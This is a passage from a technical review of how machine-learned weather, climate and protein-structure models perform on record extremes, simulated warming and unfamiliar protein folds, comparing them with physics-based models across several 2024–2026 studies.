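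For London on 19 July 2022, for example, all the models gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the physics-based members converged below the observed temperature, and by 36 hours ahead all of them were too cool. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

On records, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to HRES being a single simulation, which doesn't shrink towards the mean. But a run that was interchangeable with the ensemble's members would be above their average only about half of the time, so HRES must have differed from them in some way that mattered on those days. It ran on a finer grid than the ensemble did in 2022, which may have given it better detail, and the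 reference data were HRES's own starting states, which may have favoured it in the comparison.

Another reason for caution is that some of these records may not have been outside the range of WeatherNext 2's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues state that the version that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. A temperature that beat every value from 1979 to 2017 might have been matched in the same place in 2019.

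### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by defining records relative to 1979–2021. They tested four learned ensembles against the physics-based one on the records of 2022, at two to ten days ahead, on a coarser grid with cells 1.5 degrees wide. Their main score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, but only above the record $u$:

$$\int_{u}^{\infty}\big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz .$$

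Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, $x$ is the observed value, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}$ is 1 when $x\le z$ and 0 otherwise. If the temperature stays below the record, any probability the forecast puts above the record adds to the score. If the temperature breaks the record, giving too little probability to the temperature that occurred adds to the score. The score is proper and includes every day, whether or not a record was broken.

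For forecasts two days ahead, the four learned ensembles outperformed the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. By day ten, their advantage fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also did 16–19% better on wind two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

The researchers then raised the threshold beyond the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. For heat, the learned models' advantage grew as the threshold rose, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record in forecasts made two days ahead. It should have shrunk if the models lost their skill outside the local range. For wind, only one of the four learned models kept its advantage at every threshold and lead time.

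Most of the learned models' gain on record heat came from days without records, so the result is weaker evidence that they can extrapolate than it appears. At the record itself, giving less probability to heat records that didn't happen accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain and 54–58% of the gains of the other three learned ensembles. At the threshold farthest beyond the record, three of the four did slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble on the records that did happen. They still scored better overall because the physics-based ensemble gave such extreme heat a probability more than eight times its actual frequency.

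Avoiding false alarms is a real forecasting skill, since people would soon ignore a system that issued warnings eight times too often. Predicting how hot an unprecedented day will be is a different skill, and there is very little data to test it. This grid had 5,129 cases of record heat in 2022, but only 28 were two standard deviations beyond the record, and some of those probably belong to the same heatwave. On these 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Scoring only these cases brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because it favors an ensemble that forecasts extreme heat too often.

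Cold records are better evidence that learned models can go beyond the local record. There were 203 cases at the same depth, and all four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the records that happened. WeatherNext 2's average error score on those records was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38 against 0.74 °C).

### Which dataset counts as the truth

These studies mostly compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather, either ERA5 or the operational analysis, which is the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts each forecast. The two reconstructions differ most in the extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

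The original comparison scored each kind of model against its own dataset, which is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored all the deterministic forecasts for 2020 against both datasets. The table gives root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead. The records are those in ERA5 throughout, so only the dataset used for scoring changes.

| Model | Heat, ERA5 as truth | Heat, operational analysis as truth | Wind, ERA5 as truth | Wind, operational analysis as truth |
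|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat records, HRES went from clearly the worst to clearly the best when only the dataset used to measure errors changed. The same happened for cold records, and even for ordinary temperatures, where HRES's error was 1.60 °C against one dataset and 0.96 °C against the other. A difference of that size has little to do with extrapolation. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records whichever dataset defined the records or measured the errors.

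The ranking of learned models and HRES can reverse depending on the reference data, which weakens the check that Zhang and colleagues made by selecting cases based on the forecasts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only the heat records that both a learned model and HRES had forecast, the learned models did better when scored against ERA5, but HRES did better when scored against the operational analysis. For jointly forecast wind records, the learned models did better against ERA5, and results against the operational analysis were mixed.

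The original study did include a test that compared the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES on the operational analysis alone, and HRES performed better. The October study by Biegert and colleagues confirmed this for errors on observed records. But in both cases the reference data come from HRES's own system, which may favour HRES.

The probabilistic results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main comparison, and both learned ensembles had been adjusted to that dataset. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles' advantage was inconsistent. Three days ahead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time, but the learned ensembles did better for midday records. For 2020, an older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the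 physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but was the worst model when scored against the operational analysis.

Three of the four learned ensembles in the other study also started from ERA5. When scored against the operational analysis, they generally lost their advantage at the heat record, though most regained it further above the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growing advantage on heat may arise because ERA5 defined the records and the physics-based ensemble has a slightly different climate.

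Station readings are the closest thing to a neutral benchmark, although both datasets incorporate them. At 5,778 stations, with records defined by each station's own history, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. All members of the learned ensembles were too cool for 50–52% of station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The learned ensembles' lead on heat is therefore probably real but smaller than the main comparison suggests, and both kinds of model miss about half or more of the records at stations. Wessel and colleagues don't report the share of station records missed by the corrected physics-based ensemble. The correction might well have narrowed the gap there too.

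### Cyclones in the right place with weak winds

Tropical cyclone forecasts can be tested separately on where an extreme happens and how strong it is. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 storms of at least hurricane strength, 53 of them from 2025. For the 2025 storms, it compared the physics-based ensemble with the operational GenCast and with FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2. It turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a smooth probability map and looked up the value at the storm's true position.

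FGN gave the true position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to score, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN was also better at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. But both learned ensembles underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

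The weak winds are unlikely to be a failure to extrapolate, because hurricane-strength storms are common in the training data. The learned ensembles trained mostly on ERA5, which itself makes cyclone winds too weak. The ensembles' storms remained about as strong as ERA5's even after further training on the operational analysis, which has stronger storms. Chalumeau and colleagues see this as a sign that the original training data still influence the models, although the comparison doesn't prove it.

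The learned ensembles reproduced the link between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's peak wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so it did not directly reward getting the relationship between wind and pressure right.

Learned models also predict the timing and location of other extremes better than their strength. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature in one place fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational simulators, which moved it too slowly. The learned models didn't reproduce the sharp temperature drop. Finer simulations did, though their drop was weaker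 than the real one.

### How much of the original claim survives

The dispute began with the observation that the deterministic learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, which is correct. Other researchers found the same with newer versions and another year of data. GraphCast's single-value forecast is usually too low for the peak temperature of an unprecedented heatwave.

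The evidence that a cap on the learned models' forecasts explains their errors is much weaker. A growing shortfall doesn't show that there is a cap, since an ideal forecast of the average would also have a growing shortfall. For temperature, even the ranking of the models depends on the metric. The broader claim that learned models do worse than physics-based models when a local record is broken doesn't hold for the newer ensembles' probabilities of record heat and cold. Zhang and colleagues had expected those ensembles to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data.

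The evidence for the claim is strongest for wind. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records by either measure, and the learned ensembles' results on wind records were mixed. The cyclone results suggest that blurred training data and limited resolution at least partly cause the problem. If so, better data could fix it without adding new physics to the model.

Learned forecasters may still have limits, and FourCastNet came close to one when no comparable cyclone remained in its training data. Most local record-breaking events probably have closer parallels in the training data than that cyclone did. Wessel and colleagues claim only that any such limits don't currently make learned forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

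In November 2026, however, Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and concluded that physics-based models still forecast records better, though only a handful of the comparisons dealt with records. Their search excluded preprints, and they noted that independent tests of learned ensembles were largely lacking. Their conclusion therefore rests almost entirely on tests of deterministic models, the most comprehensive of which is the study by Zhang and colleagues.

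For the argument about compact laws, the wind results come closest to a reversal, and the winning model was a simulator that ran on a finer grid than its rivals. The only compact model in any of these comparisons was the six-constant formula that corrected the physics-based ensemble. The formula contains no physics, and it greatly improved the ensemble's forecasts of record heat.

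## Learned climate models in simulated warming

Record-breaking weather lasts a few days in one region, but global warming shifts the whole climate. Researchers can't yet compare a model's projection for 2100 with what happens. They can take a model trained on recent decades, make the sea surface 2 or 4 K warmer everywhere, and see how the simulated climate changes. (One kelvin, K, is the same size as one degree Celsius.)

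In this uniform-warming test, the model receives the sea temperatures recorded since 1979, raised by the same amount everywhere, and predicts air temperature, wind and rain. Some of the warmed sea stays within the range of the training data, since a North Sea 4 K warmer than today is colder than the tropics, but a tropical ocean warmed by 4 K has no counterpart there. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, count warming of 3 K or more as out-of-distribution, because sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 K from year to year.

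### Forecasts that start warm

A ten-day forecast from a warm starting state is an easier test of a learned weather model than a free-running simulation of several decades. The forecast's input fully describes a warm atmosphere, so a model that roughly preserves it will get most of the warming right. In the longer simulation, the starting weather soon stops mattering, and the model has to produce the warmth itself.

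In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024), Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues ran the easier test on GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS, the learned forecaster of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They started a forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The 2049 weather came from a physics-based simulation of a world 1.5 K warmer than 2023 and 2.9 K warmer than before industrialization.

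The forecasts for 2049 were about as accurate as those for 2023, which suggests that the processes driving weather from day to day don't change much in a warmer world. But the average temperature drifted:

| Drift in global temperature over ten days | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K | close to 0 | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

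AIFS drifted towards the climate of its training data, warming the colder climate and cooling the warmer one. Pangu-Weather cools in any climate, so only about 0.4 K of its drift in 2049 is due to the warm start. GraphCast's net drift for 2049 was zero only because its land cooled while its tropical oceans warmed. In all three models, the land cooled most where 2049 differed most from the present.

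AIFS's drift of 0.04 K per day hardly affects a weather forecast, but over ten days it removed more than a quarter of the 1.5 K difference between 2023 and 2049. At the same rate, the rest would disappear in another four weeks. The accuracy scores may also overstate the skill of AIFS and GraphCast, because their developers had fine-tuned both on data from the European Centre's simulator, and a version of that simulator produced the 2049 weather.

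Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, found a similar weakness in forecasts of one storm, the 2017 atmospheric river that contributed to the spillway emergency at Oroville Dam in California. They changed the starting temperatures to match either the pre-industrial climate or that of the late 21st century. The learned models predicted 5–6% more water vapour over the dam in the present climate than in the pre-industrial one, in agreement with a physics-based model. For the much larger warming expected by late century under high emissions, their response tended to be too weak.

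### Eight models in the same experiment

The most systematic free-running test is the AI Model Intercomparison Project, described by Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) in *AIMIP Phase 1*. Six groups submitted eight models, which they could train only on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979–2014. Each model then simulated 1979–2024 five times, given the observed sea temperatures, sea ice and sunlight. The last decade, 2015–2024, served as a test because it came after the training period. The groups also ran their models with the sea 2 K and 4 K warmer. The organizers compared the models with GFDL-CM4, a physics-based climate model from a US government laboratory.

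Most of the learned models had smaller biases than CM4 over the historical period, which is an achievement for models that run freely for decades. But the comparison favours them because, unlike CM4, they were fitted to ERA5, the dataset used to measure the biases.

The warmed simulations differed widely. Physics-based models predict that land warms more than the sea, partly because dry ground has less water to evaporate, and CM4 shows this pattern. Two of the learned designs came fairly close to CM4's pattern, but three models cooled the land when the sea around it became warmer. The same three also warmed the air over the ocean too little, even though they were given the sea's temperature.

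An early sign of this appeared in the test decade, which was slightly warmer than the training period. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's average temperature error over land in both periods, except for the coarse version of NeuralGCM, which is the same model as NeuralGCM-HRD with less detailed output.

| Model | Land error, 1979–2014 | Land error, 2015–2024 | Change | Land when the sea is warmed |
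|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | +0.07 K | −0.08 K | −0.15 K | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | −0.19 K | −0.40 K | −0.21 K | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather | +0.14 K | −0.07 K | −0.21 K | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ArchesWeatherGen | +0.16 K | −0.18 K | −0.34 K | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| MD-1.5 | −0.47 K | −1.15 K | −0.68 K | Cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | +0.09 K | −0.60 K | −0.69 K | Cools |
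| cBottle-1.3 | +0.09 K | −0.65 K | −0.74 K | Cools |

The three models that cooled the land had missed about 0.7 K of the land's recent warming, at least twice as much as any of the others. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, and the two ArchesWeather models are closely related. Still, the models' errors on a small extrapolation, which researchers can check against observations, seem to have been a useful warning about their behavior on a large one that researchers can't check this way.

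The models agreed somewhat better on rain. Their rain maps varied about as much as the temperature maps, but most showed heavier rain in the tropical rain belts, as CM4 did.

### Why some models cooled the land

One possible cause is the way models fill in sea temperatures over land, where none exist but most neural networks still need a number in every grid cell. cBottle, MD-1.5 and the ArchesWeather models use a constant, which stayed the same in the warming runs, so their sea temperature inputs warmed over the ocean but not over land. DLESyM interpolates from the nearest oceans, and its filled values were raised along with the rest. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM combine sea temperatures with other values over land, so they need no filling.

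Henn and colleagues think the filling may matter but doesn't fully explain the results. ACE2.1 cooled the land without any filling, while the ArchesWeather models warmed it despite a constant fill. Some of DLESyM's warming over land may well have come directly from the filled input, though, because the model's mask makes it less likely to use the filled values but doesn't prevent it.

The organizers also left carbon dioxide out of the inputs. Its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network could use it to infer the date and memorize when particular events happened, such as large El Niños. Leaving it out prevents that but also removes information about one of the causes of the warming. Henn and colleagues think this is probably why ACE2.1 underestimated the historical trend, which an earlier version with carbon dioxide as an input had reproduced.

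However, including carbon dioxide doesn't prevent the land from cooling. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), who introduced the earlier version in *ACE2*, acknowledged that its separate responses to sea temperature and carbon dioxide were "not entirely realistic". Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, trace the problem to the training data, in which the two rose together, so the data can't be used to determine how much of the warming came from each.

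Clark and colleagues gave a version of the climate model ACE2 the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The air near the surface warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, far less than in the physics-based simulator that supplied the training data. The model had learned to link too much of the past warming to carbon dioxide and too little to sea temperatures.

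The other experiment attached a simple ocean to a different version of ACE2 and suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide. A real atmosphere would warm gradually as the ocean warmed. The model's atmosphere shifted almost immediately towards the climate expected with four times as much carbon dioxide, and the lower atmosphere reached that climate in about 90 days, which violates the conservation of energy. Retraining on simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently largely corrected both faults.

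*Benchmarking regional thermodynamic trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared ACE2 and NeuralGCM with physics-based models on regional changes from 1981 to 2014. Both learned models reproduced the fast warming of the Arctic. They also matched the warming high above the tropics, which the physics-based models exaggerate. In the northern middle latitudes, ACE2 reproduced the warming at different heights better than NeuralGCM did, although only NeuralGCM contains equations of motion.

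Someone choosing a climate model by these results might well pick ACE2, but ACE2 cools the land in a uniform-warming test. Because it takes carbon dioxide as an input, it can follow the historical trend without having learned how the air responds to a warmer sea. Rucker and colleagues note that their own test stays within the training distribution, and they suggest that carbon dioxide may have given ACE2 an advantage. Even within that range, both learned models underestimated the trend in extreme heat in the US Southwest, which the physics-based models captured. Neither the learned models nor the physics-based ones reproduced the region's drying.

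The networks that predict river flow could go wrong in a similar way. In their training data, warm days are often sunny, and both warmth and sunshine dry out a catchment. A network that attributed too much of the drying to warmth could still predict past flows well, but it would predict too little flow in a warmer climate with the same amount of sunshine. A conceptual model with readable stores of water would have the same fault if it estimated evaporation from temperature alone, but a hydrologist could find the formula responsible.

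### With and without a physical core

NeuralGCM combines a conventional physics program with a neural network. The program, called the dynamical core, solves the equations for large-scale air motion. The network takes the state of the air column above each grid cell and estimates the effects of everything the core leaves out, including clouds and turbulence. The core is differentiable, so a forecast error can be traced back through its equations to calculate how much each weight in the network contributed. The developers trained the two parts together, first on six-hour forecasts and eventually on five-day ones.

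In the AIMIP runs, NeuralGCM's warming looked much like CM4's. Chen and colleagues tested a different version in more detail, against seven physics-based models. They divided each change by the number of degrees added to the sea:

| Change per degree of sea warming | Air near the surface | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Seven physics-based models, sea 4 K warmer | 1.05 K | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, sea 2 K warmer | 0.97 K | 4.2% |
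| NeuralGCM, sea 4 K warmer | 0.75 K | 4.1% |

When the sea was made 4 K warmer, the air in NeuralGCM warmed by about 3 K, compared with 4.2 K in the physics-based models. The gap was smaller in a set of one-year runs with average sea temperatures, where the air warmed by 0.89 K for each degree added to the sea. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall, because NeuralGCM doesn't simulate how the land surface changes as the climate warms.

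The simple rule that the air warms as much as the sea gives 4 K, which is closer to the physics-based models than NeuralGCM is. Another simple rule is that rain increases at the same rate as the amount of water vapour the air can hold, about 7% for each degree of warming. That would give double the physics-based figure, and NeuralGCM is much closer. Someone using only these two rules would need to understand how energy limits rainfall to know that the first is nearly right and the second isn't.

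The global averages also obscure errors higher in the atmosphere. When Chen and colleagues raised the sea temperature in simulations, NeuralGCM cooled the bottom of the tropical stratosphere far too much. They suspect the model learned this from another coincidence in the training data. The lower stratosphere has cooled in recent decades, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss, while the sea has warmed. NeuralGCM receives neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input, so it could only associate the cooling with the warmer sea.

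NeuralGCM's winds also responded differently to warming. In the physics-based models, the southern jet stream moves toward the pole by 0.38 degrees of latitude for each degree of warming, while in NeuralGCM it moved 0.64 degrees toward the equator. Chen and colleagues cite Bosong Zhang and Timothy Merlis, who credit the dynamical core with keeping NeuralGCM's response to a 2 K warming realistic. They may be right about the lower atmosphere, but even correct equations of motion can't produce the right winds if the learned part of the model heats the air in the wrong places.

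Training on short forecasts probably adds to the models' errors in the stratosphere, where some winds change over months or years. Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* that ACE2 and NeuralGCM both reproduce tropical waves that last days to weeks, but neither reproduces the reversal of the winds above the equator, which has a cycle of about 28 months. An error in such a slow cycle barely affects a forecast for the next few hours or days, so training does little to correct it.

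DLESyM learned how the atmosphere changes entirely from data. It has no dynamical core, only convolutional networks, which combine each grid cell with its neighbours in layer after layer. It still warmed the land more than the sea and came fairly close to CM4, so a plausible response doesn't require a dynamical core.

DLESyM's test was easier than NeuralGCM's, however. DLESyM predicts few variables, so Henn and colleagues could evaluate only temperature at two levels, the height of one pressure surface and rain. It doesn't simulate the stratosphere, so the test couldn't reveal errors like those NeuralGCM made there. Its training data also extended 18 months into the test decade, and its inputs over land were raised. DLESyM is good evidence that a fully learned model can respond sensibly, but these limitations make it weak evidence that such a model would do so as reliably as a hybrid.

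### The simulator as a yardstick

Agreement between learned models is weak evidence that they are right. Landsberg and colleagues compared five of the AIMIP models with five physics-based ones. For monthly land temperature, the variance between the learned models was 0.73 K² over the historical period, a third of the 2.18 K² between the physics-based models. In simulations with the sea 2 K warmer, the variance between the learned models roughly doubled, to 1.42 K². The learned models agreed about the past largely because they were all trained on the same record of it. The calculation probably understates the disagreement because it leaves out cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models in which the land cooled.

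Like the learned models, the physics-based models could mislead someone planning for heatwaves. Their average land temperatures over the historical period ranged from 0.9 K too cold to 2.8 K too warm, whereas all the learned models were within 0.5 K. The physics-based models also simulated too wide a range of temperatures compared with ERA5, while the learned models' range was too narrow by a smaller amount.

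The warming tests have no observations to compare against, and Henn and colleagues state that there is no definitive ground truth. A learned model scores well if it resembles CM4 or the average of several simulators, whose cloud rules are fitted to today's climate. A correct prediction could therefore lower the model's score where the simulators are wrong.

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, take this possibility seriously. They studied how the Earth's energy budget responds when part of the sea warms. The budget can be written as

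$$N = F + R,$$

where $N$ is the net energy the planet gains, $F$ is the push from greenhouse gases and other causes, and $R$ is the response to a warmer surface. Satellites measure $N$, but nobody can observe $R$ separately, so estimates of it depend on models. Clouds make it especially uncertain. Warming the eastern Pacific, for example, thins the low clouds there and lets in more sunlight, which adds to the warming.

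The researchers warmed and cooled 109 patches of sea in ACE2, one at a time, over a total of 2,616 simulated years. The resulting map of $R$ resembled the average of five physics-based models, but with weaker local effects. They argue that where the maps differ, there is no reason to assume in advance that the physics-based models are right. In some regions, those models disagree even on whether warming the sea makes the planet gain or lose energy.

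When Van Loon and colleagues used ACE2's map to reconstruct the effect of past warming on the energy budget, it didn't show the expected increase in energy lost to space. The fault may come from the model, its training data or both, because ACE2 doesn't conserve energy and ERA5, which it was trained on, has the wrong historical trend in $N$.

The simulators' flaws matter more for some results than for others. Three AIMIP models cool the land when the sea warms, which contradicts both basic physics and the recent past, in which land has warmed faster than the ocean. That is a failure whether or not CM4 is accurate. The physics-based models also agree closely on how much the air warms for each degree of sea warming, with most between 1.01 and 1.09 K. For smaller differences between a learned model and CM4, such as the exact pattern of rain, there is no good way yet to tell which is more accurate.

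The tests also don't address how much the sea will warm, which is one of the hardest questions in climate projection. The experimenter sets the amount, which in reality depends on $F$ and on the uncertain $R$. Beucler and colleagues conclude that learning the climate's response to greenhouse gases and other influences from observations alone appears infeasible. The success of NeuralGCM and DLESyM doesn't contradict this conclusion, because neither model had to predict the effect of carbon dioxide.

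## Protein structure predictors on unfamiliar folds, shapes and binding sites

Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, unlike a future climate, so proteins offer some of the cleanest tests of black-box predictors on unfamiliar cases.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, and the order of the amino acids is its sequence. Parts of the chain coil into α-helices, and other parts line up side by side in β-sheets. The arrangement of these helices and sheets is the protein's fold. Many proteins move between several shapes, called conformations, for example when they bind another molecule.

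AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and an alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins from other species with matching positions in the same column. The alignment is useful because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. Lee and Porter (2026) report in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that about 98% of the pairs that change together are close in space.

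One part of AlphaFold 2 turns the alignment into a table of information about the distance between every pair of amino acids, and another converts the table into atomic positions. The network then refines its result by feeding it back in several times, which is called recycling. It also gives a confidence score for each amino acid. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. It generates atomic positions by starting from random ones and gradually removing the noise.

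### Whole classes of fold left out of training

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without the code and data needed to train it. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt both and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This let them retrain the network with some folds missing from the training data, much as the cyclone researchers retrained a weather model without strong storms.

A standard classification groups about 440,000 protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, at several levels. The broadest level, class, describes whether a domain consists mostly of helices, mostly of sheets, or of both. The next level, architecture, describes how these pieces are arranged in space, and topology adds the order in which the chain connects them. The domains cover four classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

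In one set of experiments, the researchers removed 100 topologies chosen at random and trained networks on all or some of the rest. They did the same with five protein architectures. In the hardest test, one network was trained on only the mostly-helix class and another on only the mostly-sheet class. The table gives each network's accuracy on nearly 200 recently measured proteins. The score, lDDT, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms.

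| Structures used for training | Average lDDT |
|---|---|
| All topologies except the 100 removed | 0.806 |
| 50% of those topologies | 0.786 |
| 10% of those topologies | 0.678 |
| 5% of those topologies | 0.567 |
| All architectures except the five removed | 0.795 |
| 50% of those architectures | 0.763 |
| 10% of those architectures | 0.627 |
| 5% of those architectures | 0.586 |
| Mostly-helix class only | 0.689 |
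| Mostly-sheet class only | 0.713 |

The fully trained OpenFold scored about 0.90 on these proteins. But the networks in the table trained for only about 7,000 steps, by which point one trained on 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains scored just over 0.81. Reducing the variety of topologies lowered scores more than reducing the number of chains. A network trained on 10% of the topologies, or about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains.

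Because the proteins in the table include familiar folds as well as withheld ones, the researchers also tested each network on structures from the categories it had missed. The two single-class networks scored above 0.7 on domains containing both helices and sheets. Their training data did contain a few elements of the missing kind, because a "mostly helix" protein can include some sheet. On a protein made almost entirely of sheets, the helix-trained network failed to form proper sheets and put a small helix where none belongs, but neither network failed catastrophically on the two proteins that the researchers examined closely.

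This result is much better than FourCastNet's on strong cyclones, probably because a new fold consists largely of familiar pieces. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns local patterns linking sequence to structure, not whole folds. The researchers also withheld structures but not the evolutionary record, so a protein with an unfamiliar fold still came with an alignment of related sequences. Amino acids that change together across those sequences tend to touch, whatever the fold. Earlier programs had used that link to predict structures without training on any measured ones.

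Proteins with no known relatives are harder to predict because their alignments are nearly empty. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have released sequences whose measured structures aren't yet public, and research groups have submitted predictions. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, groups in the 2024 round missed none of the target folds. But *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* says this success is mainly for targets with at least a distant relative of known structure. It advises caution with proteins that have no detectable relatives and warns that those with few known relatives, such as viral proteins, may be harder to predict.

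The organisers of CASP saw signs of a plateau in those results and aimed the 2026 round at problems that deep learning had not solved. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places in that round, including one for single proteins. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines and chooses among their candidates. The method still relies on finding more relatives of a protein, and the rankings don't show how accurate any group was on proteins without relatives.

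Proteins designed on a computer have no evolutionary history, so they provide another test. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* tested AlphaFold 2 on designs in which the researchers had shifted the helices of a common natural fold into new positions. AlphaFold 2 came within 1.5 Å of the designed shape for 56.6% of them (one ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom). After further training on similar designs, it did so for 97%. The researchers suspect that the test had become easy because the new training data closely resembled it. They also compared the predictions with the designer's models instead of measured structures, so some of the original misses may have been faults in the designs.

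### Other shapes of the same protein

AlphaFold 2 normally predicts one structure for each sequence. Researchers can get others by perturbing its input, but the model might have memorized a second conformation if it was in the training data. To rule this out, Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, found proteins with two clearly different measured conformations. They trained CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2, on only one conformation from each pair and tested whether it could predict the other.

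They compared structures by TM-score. For a chain of $L$ amino acids,

$$\text{TM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid $i$, after rotating and shifting one structure to give the highest score. The constant $d_0$ grows with the length of the chain and is about 3.7 Å for 100 amino acids. A perfect prediction scores 1. If half of a protein matches perfectly and the other half has swung far away on a hinge, the score is about 0.5.

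Bryant and Noé counted two conformations as different if their TM-scores differed by more than 0.2, which gave them 244 withheld conformations. They evaluated the 155 for which CFold could get at least the rough fold right. For each protein they generated about 100 predictions, each from a different random sample of the alignment, and counted a prediction as a success if it scored above 0.8.

| Difference between the two conformations | Withheld conformations predicted | Success rate |
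|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 78 of 138 | 57% |
| Above 0.4 | 3 of 17 | 18% |
| All | 81 of 155 | 52% |

CFold's overall rate is 52%. Lee and Porter give it as 57%, but that figure covers only the moderate changes. The overall rate is impressive for shapes the network had never seen, but it is less useful in practice than it sounds because Bryant and Noé picked the best of about 100 predictions by comparing them with the measured structure. CFold's confidence score was a poor guide to which predictions were right, and 30% of all predictions matched neither known conformation well.

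CFold doesn't seem to have learned when a protein changes shape. In 42 of the 52 proteins for which it found both conformations, the trigger was the binding of a small molecule, which CFold doesn't receive as an input. Bryant and Noé also found no relationship between how much the network's internal representations behind the two conformations differed and how much the structures did. They suspect that the network varies its output more or less at random, within limits set by the contacts it has inferred. That would explain why moderate changes are easier to predict. When a protein bends at a hinge, most of the amino acids that touched before still touch afterwards, so one set of contacts is consistent with both shapes.

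### Proteins that switch folds

Some proteins change much more than that. The tail of the bacterial protein RfaH forms helices while it rests against the rest of the protein, but refolds into a β-sheet when RfaH binds to RNA polymerase and a particular stretch of DNA. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds. Most of the contacts between residues change in a switch, so an alignment that mainly supports one fold is little help in predicting the other.

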